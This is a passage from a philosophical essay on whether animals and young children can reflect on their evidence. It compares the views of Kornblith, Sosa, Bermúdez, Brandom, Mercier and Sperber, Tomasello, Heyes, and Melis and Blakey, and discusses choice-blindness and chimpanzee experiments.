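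Keil thinks that reasons exist only where someone adopts a fact as a reason, within the practice of asking people why they did something and answering. Animals take no part in this practice. We can judge a dog's behaviour in the light of the facts, but the dog can't decide what counts in favour of an action. Keil calls it a misuse of words to say that dogs and people both act for reasons.

This dispute is partly about words. Glock and Keil could agree that a dog running out of a burning building noticed the fire, wanted to escape and never considered whether fire is a good reason to leave, yet still disagree about whether it acted for a reason. Glock would use "acting for a reason" to describe what the dog and a fleeing person have in common, while Keil would use it for something the person can do and the dog can't.

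Even if both sides gave up the word "rational", they would still disagree about what happens in a person's mind when she responds to evidence without reflecting on it. In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann contrasts a one-level view, on which every exercise of rationality involves reflection, with the two-level view he favours, on which only some exercises do. On the two-level view, a woman who hears a rattle and reaches for the box without another thought may be doing the same thing as a chimpanzee that does so. Boyle thinks she is not, because her capacity to reflect has changed what it is for her to perceive.

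A defender of the two-level view needs to say what responding to a reason involves, if not a thought about it. Hofmann takes up a proposal by Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan. On their account, the woman believes for a good reason that there is food in the box if her belief is sustained by a competence to revise it should the rattle stop being a good enough reason. This competence is a kind of know-how, and she could have it without any opinion about reasons, much as a cyclist can keep her balance without knowing any mechanics. The know-how is quite demanding, though. The rattle stops being a good reason when she learns that a stone made the noise, so the competence should make her less confident then, and not only when she looks inside and finds no food.

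### A clever bird and a closed road

Kornblith thinks that animals both respond to evidence and reason. *Reasoning and Reflection* (Boghossian 2016) discusses his main example, the piping plover, a small shore bird that lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. If the same person walks past every day and never disturbs the nest, the plover stops pretending for that person, but it starts again when a stranger takes the same path. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at birdshot pellets however many it swallows. Kornblith argues that the plover must combine what it sees now with stored information about the past. He counts this as reasoning, since one informational state leads to another because of what the two states are about.

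Boghossian objects that far too much would then count as reasoning. Sensors in the brain and arteries detect a rise in carbon dioxide and the brain makes us breathe faster, but nobody would call this reasoning. Requiring the states to be beliefs does not help. Whenever a certain depressive person thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think "but there is so much suffering in the world". His first thought causes the second because of what it is about, yet he isn't inferring anything. According to Boghossian, this is because he doesn't take the first thought to support the second. To infer something, a person must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason.

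He describes the plover as following a slightly longer built-in rule than the frog, something like "if there is a threat and not a certain further condition, perform". This underestimates the bird, which has to learn from experience which walker is harmless because no built-in rule could identify that person. But the learning may be no more than habituation to a familiar person, so the plover's behavior shows that an animal can use past experience, but not that it draws conclusions.

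The argument relies on examples of people as much as on plovers. Kornblith describes Ben, who believes that he can get home by turning left on Main Street. When Ben finds the road closed for construction, he stops believing this without first thinking about what he believes and then about his wish to have consistent beliefs. Boghossian accepts this description but answers that Ben may tacitly take the construction to count against his belief. He gives the example of someone learning to operate an unfamiliar lift. At first she follows the instructions step by step, and later she presses the right buttons while thinking about other things. The instructions still guide her, and she will try to recall them if something goes wrong. With reasoning, he adds, the guidance may have been tacit from the start.

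This protects his account from Ben, but it makes the account harder to use against animals. If a person can take a fact to support a belief without ever explicitly thinking so, we need to know why a chimpanzee could not. Boghossian says he can offer little help in explaining what tacit guidance is. Until someone explains it, it is difficult to distinguish a creature that tacitly takes a rattle to be evidence from one that just responds to it.

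### Kornblith's regress

One traditional reason for demanding reflection is that beliefs we form without checking may be badly founded, so we should approve them only after examining our reasons. Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that nobody could meet this demand, because it leads to the regress that reflectivists face if they require actual reflection. The belief that approves the first one is either unexamined, and so unjustified by the same standard, or it rests on a further approving belief, which must be examined in turn. If the demand were correct, no belief would be justified.

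Kornblith concludes that unexamined beliefs can be justified. He also thinks philosophers have treated reflection as if it were free of the faults it is supposed to correct. If our ordinary ways of forming beliefs are sometimes unreliable, our ways of forming beliefs about our beliefs may be too.

Most reflectivists escape the regress by requiring only the ability to reflect, as Hofmann notes McDowell does. Others could say that the woman needs good grounds for approving her belief, but doesn't need to approve it. If food has always rattled in these boxes, she has grounds for thinking that the rattle is good evidence, even if the thought has never occurred to her. This also stops the regress, but a chimpanzee with the same experience seems to have the same grounds. The difference may be that the chimpanzee can't use them to assess its belief, so the reflectivist needs to require that ability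 after all.

If the point of reflection is to catch badly founded beliefs, someone who has the ability to reflect but never uses it will catch none. A reflectivist who retreats to requiring only the ability therefore needs a different reason for valuing it, such as the accountability that McDowell emphasises.

### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa's theory of knowledge partly supports both sides. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is "apt" if it hits the target because of the archer's skill rather than a lucky gust of wind, and a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief comes from a competence the believer can rely on in the circumstances. If the woman can tell a food rattle from other noises, she has animal knowledge that there is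 food in the box. If she also rightly judges that her hearing is good and that rattles are a dependable sign, she has reflective knowledge.

Reflectivists have to concede more here than their opponents do. If Sosa is right, a chimpanzee can know that there is food in the box without being able to say or think why, though a higher grade of knowledge may be open only to creatures able to assess themselves. Kornblith rejects this ranking in *On Reflection* and again in *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*. He argues that if a second look makes the woman's beliefs more reliable, it improves them in the way better hearing would, and we need no separate kind of knowledge. If it does not make them more reliable, he sees no improvement. Sosa sometimes says that a person's view of her own reliability can be implicit, and Kornblith replies that other animals may then have one too.

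Kornblith's objection assumes that only reliability makes one belief better than another as a belief. Ambardekar (2024) points out this assumption and contrasts it with an older tradition. John Stuart Mill, for instance, thought that people need to consider the objections to an opinion to really understand it. Someone who has worked through the objections to a true belief may be no more likely to be right than someone who has taken it from a good textbook, but she understands better why it is true. Kornblith would have to deny that this understanding improves her knowledge, or show that the improvement can be explained in terms of reliability.

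Sosa's distinction would be less useful for comparing species if adults could not have animal knowledge on its own. Sanford Goldberg and Jonathan Matheson argued in 2020 that they cannot. Melis (2023), in *Normative Defeaters and the Alleged Impossibility of Mere Animal Knowledge*, explains their reasoning with the case of Norman, who is clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Norman suddenly comes to believe that the president is in New York. Since he has no idea where the belief came from, he ought to doubt it. Goldberg and Matheson say that this undermines his justification even if he never thinks about it. They conclude that a reflective person's belief is not knowledge unless it looks well founded from her own point of view, and that when it does, her knowledge is reflective. If so, an adult and a chimpanzee would never know anything in the same way, which would support Boyle's view.

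Melis agrees about Norman, but thinks that the argument leaves out the time it takes to acquire knowledge. The woman who hears the rattle and reaches for the box has not yet asked whether the rattle is good evidence. If she asked, she would rightly answer that it is. Until she asks, in Melis's view, she has only animal knowledge. Goldberg and Matheson could insist that being ready to give that answer is enough for reflective knowledge. But they would then be calling her knowledge reflective although she has not reflected, and it would be less clear how it differs in kind from the chimpanzee's.

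### How well adults know their own reasons

Kornblith relies on psychological evidence that adults are often bad at identifying their reasons, which matters if rational belief requires that ability. The classic source is *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, which they presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, 52 people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. The pair on the far left was chosen by 12 per cent of people, the next two by 17 and 31 per cent, and the pair on the far right by 40 per cent. When the researchers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by working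 out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing what went on in their own minds.

Critics soon questioned this inference. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that experimenters discover such effects by comparing groups, while a participant sees only her own case. About 21 people chose the pair on the right, and we would expect about 13 to have done so if position had made no difference. Many of the 21 may therefore have been correct to say that position did not affect them. Ben Newell and David Shanks also suggested, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), that shoppers who looked along the row may have preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. In that case, position affected how good the stockings seemed, and a shopper who said that she chose a pair for its quality was telling the truth about her reason. She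 knew why she chose the pair, even though she did not know what made it seem better.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided the problem of comparing groups in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three of each person's fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting later suspicions. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Raters found no difference between these explanations and those for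 real choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

This is good evidence that people can invent reasons without knowing it, and that a confident, detailed explanation can be false. It is weaker evidence about how often people misreport their reasons for choices they did make. "Why did you choose her?" has no correct answer when the person chose someone else, and people who failed to notice the switch may have forgotten the face. They may also have had hardly any reasons for their original choice, which was a passing preference between strangers.

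Later experiments have extended the effect to opinions. In a study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), 160 people filled in a questionnaire about moral principles or current issues, and the experimenters secretly reversed the wording of two statements. When participants went through their answers with the experimenters, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people describe carefully how they had decided. With this help, people detected the switch 80 per cent of the time. The interviews may have improved people's memory for the faces as well as their grasp of their reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from self-knowledge.

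People explain their choices more accurately when there is more for them to report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) studied choices between options that differed in several features. They used people's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to them, and found that people's own accounts of this were largely accurate. Errors like those of the stocking shoppers are therefore a poor guide to how accurately people explain choices they made by comparing options feature by feature.

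A person who is wrong about what caused her belief may still be able to judge how well the evidence supports it. A doctor may suspect pneumonia because of a patient she saw last week, and sincerely deny that this influenced her. She can still see from the X-ray that the lungs are clear and give up the diagnosis, without knowing what first led her to it. People are often lax about checking their beliefs against the evidence, but neither the stocking study nor the photograph study tested whether they can do it. Kornblith's evidence counts against philosophers who think we can tell by introspection why we believe what we do. It does not show that people never assess their reasons, or that their beliefs are no better when they do.

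## The view that reflection comes from language and argument with others

The people who explained choices they had never made were still giving reasons to someone who had asked for them, which no other animal does, as far as anyone knows. Several philosophers and psychologists think that reflection comes from exchanges like this. They argue that humans can assess their own evidence because they have language, or because they argue, cooperate and learn with other people. They disagree about how much of the ability communication explains, and so about whether an animal could have any of it.

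### Thoughts in the form of sentences

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that animals and infants think, often in sophisticated ways, but denies that they can think about thoughts. Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, restates and defends the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. To assess how well one thought supports another, a person must consciously hold both in mind.
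2. Whether one thought supports another depends on how the thoughts are built up, so she must hold them in a form that shows their structure.
3. Of the forms in which people can consciously hold a thought, only sentences show its structure.
4. So only a creature with language can assess how well its evidence supports its beliefs.

He illustrates structure with the thought that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant. Anyone who can think this can also think other things about the church, and can think of other objects as being to the left of something. The sentence has a separate part for each of these abilities. A mental picture of the street shows the church on the left, but it also shows the doors, the windows and the distance between the buildings, and nothing in it indicates which of these facts the thought is about.

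The third premise is the most doubtful. Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente pointed out in 2010 that people usually talk to themselves in fragments such as "the meeting!" If a fragment needs interpreting before it expresses a whole thought, a sentence seems to have no advantage over a map. Bermúdez replies that the interpretation happens before the words reach consciousness, which would explain why we rarely wonder what our own inner speech means. But then a fragment can stand for a thought without showing the thought's structure, and perhaps an image could too. Bermúdez also doubts that people rely on fragments when they check an argument, which is a better reply.

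According to *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, Bermúdez appears to confuse thoughts with the things that represent them. A person can doubt the first thing Amy told them this morning without going over Amy's words. It is less clear that they could judge how well a particular piece of evidence supports Amy's claim without recalling what the claim was.

Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, argue that experiments have already refuted Bermúdez's view. In one, by Evans and Brooks (1981), people judged whether conclusions followed from premises while repeating a counting sequence, which makes it hard to talk silently to oneself. They did no worse than people who weren't repeating a sequence, and they answered faster. However, the experimenters supplied the premises and conclusions in words, and Bermúdez allows that a written or spoken sentence can serve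 the same purpose as inner speech.

Bernués and Jorba also cite studies of children too young to have developed inner speech, which psychologists usually date to the age of six or seven. Antonia Langenhoff and colleagues (2024), for example, found that children aged four to six became less sure which toys belonged to a made-up category when a supposed expert disagreed with them. The study suggests that people can reflect without inner speech, but it does not show that they could do so without language, because these children could talk and understood questions about how sure they were.

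Bermúdez's account implies a difference in kind, but he draws the line in a different place from Davidson, who denied that animals have any thoughts at all. Bermúdez credits animals with simpler versions of the abilities he reserves for language users. An animal may track what another can see without attributing beliefs to it, and may reason by elimination without having the concepts "or" and "not". So a chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of a rattling box could conclude that it should look elsewhere, yet be unable to think that the rattle was poor evidence. His view is hard to test because he can attribute almost any success by an animal to one of these simpler abilities.

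### Answering for what one says

Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), focuses more on what people do when they make claims than on the form of their thoughts. A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red. A child may do the same, but she also knows that a red thing is coloured and is not green. When she calls an apple red, she takes on a commitment. If someone objects that it only looks red under this light, she has to defend her claim or withdraw it. In Brandom's view, speakers keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to and are entitled to claim, and to have reasons is to take part in this practice.

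This is again a difference in kind. Melis and Monsó list Brandom among the philosophers who reserve rationality for humans and among those who doubt that animals form beliefs. He thinks a claim can stand without advance justification until somebody has grounds to challenge it. The woman who reaches for the rattling box can therefore have a reason before anyone asks her for one, because she belongs to a community in which people could ask.

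The parrot is an easy case, because all it does with the word "red" is say it. But suppose a chimpanzee knows there is only one piece of food, hears it rattle in one box and stops searching the other. It treats food in the first box as ruling out food in the second, much as the child treats red as ruling out green. Brandom could answer that the chimpanzee merely has a reliable habit and is not accountable to anyone for being right. But the gazelle at the waterhole is not accountable to anyone either, and the rustle still counts against its belief that it is safe to drink.

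### Reasons for other people

In a 2011 article, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber noted that researchers had studied at length how people reason but had said very little about why. They developed their answer in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), proposing that humans evolved the ability to think about reasons in order to justify themselves, persuade others, and judge the arguments that others offer them. People mostly find arguments for what they already think and settle for weak ones, whereas we would expect them to look hard for flaws in their own arguments if reasoning existed to improve their own beliefs. On their account, a speaker can begin with a weak argument because the listener will object if it isn't good enough, but the listener has to be more careful because a bad argument could mislead her.

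Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. In their first experiment, 237 adults in the United States solved five logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with their own answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds.

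On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and argument as someone else's, and told the participant they had given a different answer. This was the correct answer for participants who had been wrong, and a common mistake for those who had been right.

When the researchers later described the trick, 53 per cent of participants said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56 per cent had rejected the argument they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. The rejection rate was 66 per cent for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41 per cent for arguments supporting right ones.

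In the second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then wrote an argument and could change their answer. Writing the argument made little difference. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, 13 per cent of people with a right answer changed it, as did 17 per cent of those with a wrong one. The researchers then presented people's own arguments as someone else's. People who didn't notice the switch rejected 69 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 per cent of the arguments for right ones.

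Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the analysis leaves out everyone who noticed the trick, and that these people tended to do well on the problems. Some of the others may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they missed the switch, but not why they rejected their own bad arguments more often than their good ones. The switch itself may explain that, because people who had been wrong now saw the correct answer under their own name, and some may have recognised it as correct without finding any fault in the argument against it. People also rejected about four in ten of their own good arguments.

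Even if people judge other people's arguments better than their own, this is only modest evidence about how reasoning evolved. Many people also spot misprints more easily in someone else's writing than in their own, but reading did not develop for that purpose.

Disagreement may also be what makes people careful, rather than the presence of another person. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine an argument more closely when they reject its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a study in which people rated equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect the ratings. A person can also encounter disagreement alone, when new evidence conflicts with what she believes.

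According to Mercier and Sperber, animals draw inferences, and people do the same most of the time, but humans also have a mechanism that deals with reasons. This mechanism differs in kind from anything in other animals but leaves perception and ordinary inference much as they were, so the view is what Boyle calls an additive theory.

### Cooperation in several steps

In *Précis of A Natural History of Human Thinking*, the comparative and developmental psychologist Tomasello recalls arguing in 1999 that only humans understand others as having intentions. Later experiments suggested that great apes know what others are trying to do and whether a competitor can see food, so he needed a different explanation of why apes have no language or institutions.

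In his 2014 book, Michael Tomasello traces reflection to cooperation. He argues that apes think mainly for their own ends, often to compete. About 400,000 years ago, early humans began to pursue joint goals with a partner and had to consider the partner's point of view. Later, whole groups came to share conventions and norms by which anyone's thinking could be judged right or wrong. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) treat reasons as the "capstone" of this history. They think that people who already coordinated their actions and beliefs began to coordinate their reasons for them too, and that this drove the rapid innovation of the last several tens of thousands of years. For instance, if two hunters disagree about where the herd has gone, they can compare the tracks each has seen, and the group can keep the better method of tracking.

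Emptywheel's *Great Apes as Rational Agents* (2023) discusses Tomasello's more recent account, in which apes have a reflective level of control over their decisions. Its examples include chimpanzees that tear off a twig and strip its leaves to fish for termites. Making a tool takes foresight, but an animal could do it without considering whether it has good evidence for anything.

This history of steps suggests a difference of degree, but the developmental psychologist Henrike Moll doubts that Tomasello can settle on that view. Moll (2016) objects that he wavers between an additive and a transformative account. On the additive account, humans have the same individual intelligence as apes and also cooperate. Moll argues for the transformative account, on which sharing goals and attention with others changes all of a person's thinking, including how she uses a tool when she is alone. Tomasello's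 comparisons between apes and children seem to fit the additive account better, because he usually treats an ape and a child who solve the same problem as using the same skill.

### Learning what confidence means

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own mental states, and researchers dispute whether it requires thoughts about thoughts. In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), Heyes, Bang and colleagues distinguish an implicit form, which is automatic, from an explicit form, which is conscious, takes up working memory and can usually be reported. A skilled typist slows down slightly after hitting a wrong key. She needs only implicit metacognition to do this, but she needs the explicit form to tell someone that she made a mistake. Heyes and colleagues think that infants may inherit a capacity for implicit metacognition, and that people learn the explicit form mainly from one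 another.

A child has to learn to tell uncertainty from other feelings, such as fear, and to learn what it indicates and how to convey it to others. Games such as peek-a-boo may help, because the child is alternately certain and uncertain about the adult's face, and the adult supplies words for each state. Adults go on learning what their feelings indicate. They tend to believe statements that are easy to take in, but when experimenters gave them a series of easy false statements and difficult true ones, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In another experiment, feedback about people's confidence on a perceptual task also made their confidence more accurate on a memory task.

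These results show that people can learn to interpret their own confidence differently, but they are weaker evidence that the learning has to be cultural. Heyes and colleagues count it as cultural because the experimenters arranged what people would learn, but someone could also discover from her own mistakes that she often gets seemingly easy questions wrong. Their evidence from schools is more direct, since pupils whose teachers train them to question themselves learn more from what they read. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that no twin study has measured how much genes affect the accuracy of people's confidence.

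*The role of metacognition in human social interactions* compares explicit metacognition at the start of life to a blank slate, which we learn to fill largely through conversation, stories and pictures. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* connects metacognition with the demands of conversation, in which people have to notice when they haven't understood and ask for clarification. It suggests that the ability probably spread through both genes and cultural learning.

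Heyes and colleagues compare explicit metacognition to reading, which teachers build out of mechanisms that evolved for recognising small objects. If they are right, adult humans differ widely from apes, but the difference consists largely in what communities pass on, and people vary in how much of it they acquire. They leave open whether explicit metacognition requires language. Their account is also mostly about confidence, and a person can say "I'm not sure there is food in the box" without having judged whether the box's rattle is good evidence of food.

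### Reasoning alone and reasoning together

Reflection could be useful to an animal that has no one to argue with. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle in one box and sees crumbs beside another has to choose which sign to rely on, and it may go hungry if it chooses badly. Schleihauf and colleagues think that chimpanzees weigh evidence in such cases. One of them, Jan Engelmann, told Scientific American that it is "very hard to explain" the animals' behaviour without some notion of reflection. If he is right, reflection did not begin with language or argument.

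Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in that research, agrees that some reflection is going on. He says its form is unclear and that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. Bermúdez would deny that pictures could show an animal how well a sign supports a belief.

Engelmann and Schleihauf still consider argument important. Interviewed for Krywko's *The evolution of rationality* (2025), Engelmann describes several levels of rationality. He expects many animals to change their minds when they meet stronger evidence, but among nonhuman animals he expects only chimpanzees, and maybe bonobos, to have the more advanced reflective kind. He says humans also have "social rationality", meaning that they comment on one another's thinking and improve it. Schleihauf told Scientific American that humans are special because "we give and ask for reasons". The phrase is Brandom's, but he thinks nobody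 has reasons until this practice exists, whereas Schleihauf thinks the practice improves an ability that apes can already use alone. She speaks of a gradual continuum in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking*, but treats teaching and argument as uniquely human.

In a later experiment, chimpanzees gave more weight to a competitor's choice when the competitor had better evidence than they did. But they cannot ask the competitor what its evidence was or point out a mistake in how it interpreted that evidence.

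Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, investigated whether two chimpanzees could reason better than one. They dropped food into a tube shaped like an upside-down U, which let it fall from either end, and tested 24 chimpanzees alone, then in pairs, then alone again. More than half of the chimpanzees covered both ends without any help, though the researchers had expected single animals to guard one end, as in most earlier studies, and pairs to guard one end each. The chimpanzees covered both ends more often with a partner present, perhaps because they were competing for the food. Company may therefore have made individual chimpanzees more careful without the pair reasoning together. The same effect could explain some of the benefit that people get from reasoning in groups, and an experiment on social rationality would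 need to separate it from the benefit of hearing other people's reasons.

### The solitary ape and the child who cannot yet argue

The accounts make different predictions about an ape that has only itself to rely on and about a child who can't yet defend her beliefs.

| Account | A solitary ape | A child who cannot yet argue |
|---|---|---|
| Bermúdez | Reasons about boxes and stones, but cannot consider whether a rattle supports its belief | Can assess her reasons once she can put the relevant thoughts into sentences |
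| Brandom | Responds reliably, but has no reasons | Has reasons only so far as she can answer for what she says |
| Mercier and Sperber | Draws inferences without thinking about reasons | Begins to think about reasons when she has to justify herself or judge what others tell her |
| Tomasello | Can reflect on its own decisions, but not by standards shared with a group | Can reflect on her decisions before she can defend them |
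| Heyes and colleagues | Monitors itself automatically at most | Monitors herself automatically, and becomes able to do so explicitly as others teach her |

An ape tested alone has usually grown up in company, so it could be using a skill it learned from others, as a person does when she argues with herself. But chimpanzees do not exchange reasons. If a chimpanzee that chooses a box by itself really assesses its evidence, it cannot have learned to do so by arguing. This is a problem for most of these accounts, though Tomasello's can accommodate it most easily.

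The child's behaviour is harder to interpret. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) describe Tomasello's view that children become committed to a group at about three, when they protest if someone breaks a shared commitment, and start to make argumentative moves at six or seven. A four-year-old who stops trusting a rattle after seeing the stone, but cannot say why, already has language in which she might have thought about it, and has spent years hearing adults explain themselves. Her behaviour would show that assessing evidence doesn't depend on being good at arguing, but she may still have gained the ability through language and other people.

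An infant with hardly any language would be a better test. If she treated the stone as a reason to distrust the rattle, Mercier and Sperber would have to say that she had only drawn an inference about the box, and Heyes and colleagues would have to say that she had monitored herself automatically. When an adult later asks her "how do you know?", the adult assumes that something led her to her belief. If reflection comes from such exchanges, she has to learn to notice what that was by being asked. But being asked may only give her words for something she could already notice.

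## The view that reflection begins before language and grows by degrees

Melis, Monsó and Blakey think that a child can begin to assess her evidence before anyone asks her about it, and that some animals may be able to assess theirs too. They accept Korsgaard's two marks of reflection, but think that a creature can identify and assess evidence in a simple way without language. On their view, adult reflection grows out of this simpler ability.

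### Distrusting a source

The simple kind that Melis and Monsó have in mind is distrust. Suppose that an informant has often pointed a chimpanzee to the wrong box, and the chimpanzee comes to think that this informant is unreliable. In steps, their argument is this:

1. If the chimpanzee responds properly to the thought "this source is unreliable", it will reject or at least doubt what the informant indicates next.
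2. To do so, it must pick out the informant's next gesture as a piece of evidence.
3. It must also judge that this evidence is likely to be misleading.
4. A creature that identifies a piece of evidence and assesses it is reflecting on it.
5. The chimpanzee can do this without language or a thought about a thought, because it is thinking about an informant and a gesture, not about a belief.
6. So a creature with neither language nor thoughts about thoughts could reflect on its evidence.

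The gazelle at the waterhole does something simpler, because the rustle it responds to is first-order evidence. The informant's unreliability is higher-order evidence, and Melis and Monsó think a creature can't respond to it properly without thinking about evidence.

A lot depends on the word "properly", since, as Melis and Monsó accept, the chimpanzee might stop following the informant just because it has lost interest. They suggest that better evidence would be an animal that ignored the unreliable source the first time they met in a new setting, but still followed a source that had been reliable. They cite studies of monkeys, dogs and apes which suggest that some animals may do this, but the argument itself shows only what reflection without language could be like.

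Melis and Monsó also consider a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Curious animals might ask themselves wordless "why?" questions, and people reflect on their reasons by answering such questions. They reply that most curiosity is about what something is, where it is or when it will happen. Even for "why is the food in a box?", "because the human put it there" is a good answer, and it gives a cause rather than a reason to believe anything.

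### Three bad tips

Melis and Blakey ask how anyone could first come to think that a source is unreliable. Adults often hear it from someone else. For example, a stranger gives you directions to the post office, and a traffic warden then tells you that the stranger is a pathological liar. A child who can't yet follow such a warning has to find out for herself, as you might with a new colleague who says he will come to the meeting, join you for lunch and send you a document, but does none of these things.

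Suppose a child is looking for a sweet. In each of three rounds Sam points to a hiding place, she believes him, and she finds nothing there. Melis and Blakey treat responding to evidence as a function, which takes evidence as its input and gives a belief as its output. If we call the function R, the child's responses look like this:

- R(she sees that the red box is empty) = the sweet is not in the red box
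- R(she sees that the blue box is empty) = the sweet is not in the blue box
- R(she sees that the bag is empty) = the sweet is not in the bag
- R(not in the red box, not in the blue box, not in the bag) = Sam is unreliable

In each of the first three lines, one piece of evidence produces one belief. The last line is many-to-one, because three inputs produce one belief, and recursive, because the child applies the procedure to its earlier results. Melis and Blakey argue that she needs no new ability for this. She could already drop a belief when she saw it was false, and she could already generalise, as children do when they conclude from a few barking dogs that dogs bark. Yet she now has a thought about the quality of evidence, and the next time Sam points, she can dismiss his tip before forming a belief.

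However, the three inputs to the last line are about a sweet and some hiding places, and none of them mentions Sam. The child might connect them with him by noticing that she believed him three times and was wrong each time. Melis and Blakey's own summary comes close to this, since the learner notices that she has revised several beliefs based on the same source. But that is a thought about her beliefs, and their account was meant to work without such thoughts. She might instead notice that Sam pointed to three places and that none of them held a sweet. This requires no thought about beliefs, but it supports only a generalisation about the world, that there are no sweets where Sam points.

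An intermediate possibility is that she concludes that things are not as Sam indicates, whether he is pointing to a sweet or telling her where her shoes are. A rule about sweets would not cover the shoes, so a test in a new setting is useful. Her conclusion is about Sam's tips, not anyone's beliefs, but it treats the tips as things that can be right or wrong. Davidson would say that nobody can understand this distinction without the concept of belief, but his argument for that was weak. This intermediate thought is the best candidate for what Melis and Blakey need.

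After Sam has been wrong three times out of three, the child may also learn more than to distrust him. If there are only two boxes and Sam always points to the wrong one, she should look in the other, because his pointing is good evidence for the opposite of what he means to convey. An undermining defeater is supposed to leave the question open, which is the right response to someone who is right only as often as he would be by guessing. So a learner needs a source with a mixed record to discover undermining rather than just a reversed signal.

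### Whether "unreliable" already contains the idea of belief

Evidence is always evidence for believing something. One could therefore object that "this source is unreliable" is short for "this source of evidence for believing such-and-such is unreliable", which only someone with the concept of belief could think. Melis and Blakey agree that fully understanding the thought requires that concept, but they reply that a child does not start with a full understanding. They compare her grasp of evidence to her grasp of an ordinary concept such as *glass*.

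| Stage | *Glass* | *Evidence* |
|---|---|---|
| No grasp | She has seen glasses but does not group them together | She believes what the evidence supports and drops beliefs that turn out false, but has no thoughts about evidence |
| Partial grasp | She counts several glasses as the same sort of thing, but may confuse them with cups | She groups pieces of evidence together and judges that those from one source are bad, but cannot say what evidence is for |
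| Full grasp | She can explain that a glass is a container without a handle that people drink from | She can explain that evidence supports believing something, or taking some other attitude towards it |

We readily say that a child thinks there is a glass on the table, even if her grasp of this is only partial. Melis and Blakey conclude that a child with a partial grasp of evidence can likewise think that a source is unreliable. They suggest that she might reach a full grasp through disagreement. She would first notice that other people respond to their surroundings much as she does, so they can be sources of evidence too. She would then see that they can take different things to be true than she does, which would give her the beginnings of the concept of belief. Once she has that concept, she can understand what evidence is evidence for.

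The comparison with glasses is less helpful for animals. Adults who know what a glass is correct the child when she gets it wrong, and one reason we call her grasp partial is that we know what it will become. A chimpanzee that has learned to distrust an informant will never be able to explain what evidence is. We might say either that it partly grasps the concept of evidence or that it fully grasps a simpler concept, such as that of an informant who is usually wrong. To decide between these descriptions, we would need to know how widely the chimpanzee applies the concept, for instance whether it treats a misleading noise and a misleading informant as having something in common.

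The standard for full grasp also seems too high. Many adults assess evidence competently but would struggle to state a rule for what counts as evidence. If their grasp is only partial, then partial grasp is clearly enough for reflection. But "partial grasp" would then apply to both a good detective and a toddler who distrusts Sam, and we would learn little from the term about how much they have in common.

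### A new kind of mind or more of the same

A reflectivist could accept all these stages as a description of how a child becomes rational. On this view, partial grasp is a precondition of reflection, and the child's mind changes in kind only when she can think "I believe this because of that". Melis and Blakey agree that children's minds change a great deal. A seven-year-old can wonder what job she would like when she grows up, which she could not do at three. But they point out that an 18-year-old who has learned calculus can also do things she could not do at seven, and nobody concludes that she has a different kind of mind.

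Most reflectivists today do not believe that the mind is a separate substance from the body. In their main reply, Melis and Blakey argue that these reflectivists must therefore hold that reflection depends on cognitive mechanisms that unreflective creatures lack. If reflection depends only on dropping false beliefs and generalising, which unreflective creatures can already do, the difference in kind disappears.

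This argument moves too quickly from the claim that two abilities share mechanisms to the claim that they are the same in kind. A child who can count on by one can work out five plus three by counting on three times, but she may not yet understand addition well enough to see that three plus five must give the same answer. When she does, her understanding could be new even if it required no new mechanism. Boyle could similarly say that reflection is a new capacity built from existing mechanisms. Melis and Blakey have a better case against Davidson's worry that nobody could explain how a child gets from one sort of mind to the other. If each step is small and makes sense given the one before, a reflectivist who insists on a difference in kind has to say at which step it appears and why it appears there.

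A partial grasp of belief may already count as reflection, since Korsgaard's two marks of reflection do not include an understanding of belief. A child who recognizes Sam's tip as a tip and judges it untrustworthy seems to have both marks. But she can't ask whether she herself ought to believe what she does, which is the question that interests Korsgaard and McDowell most.

### Hofmann's two levels

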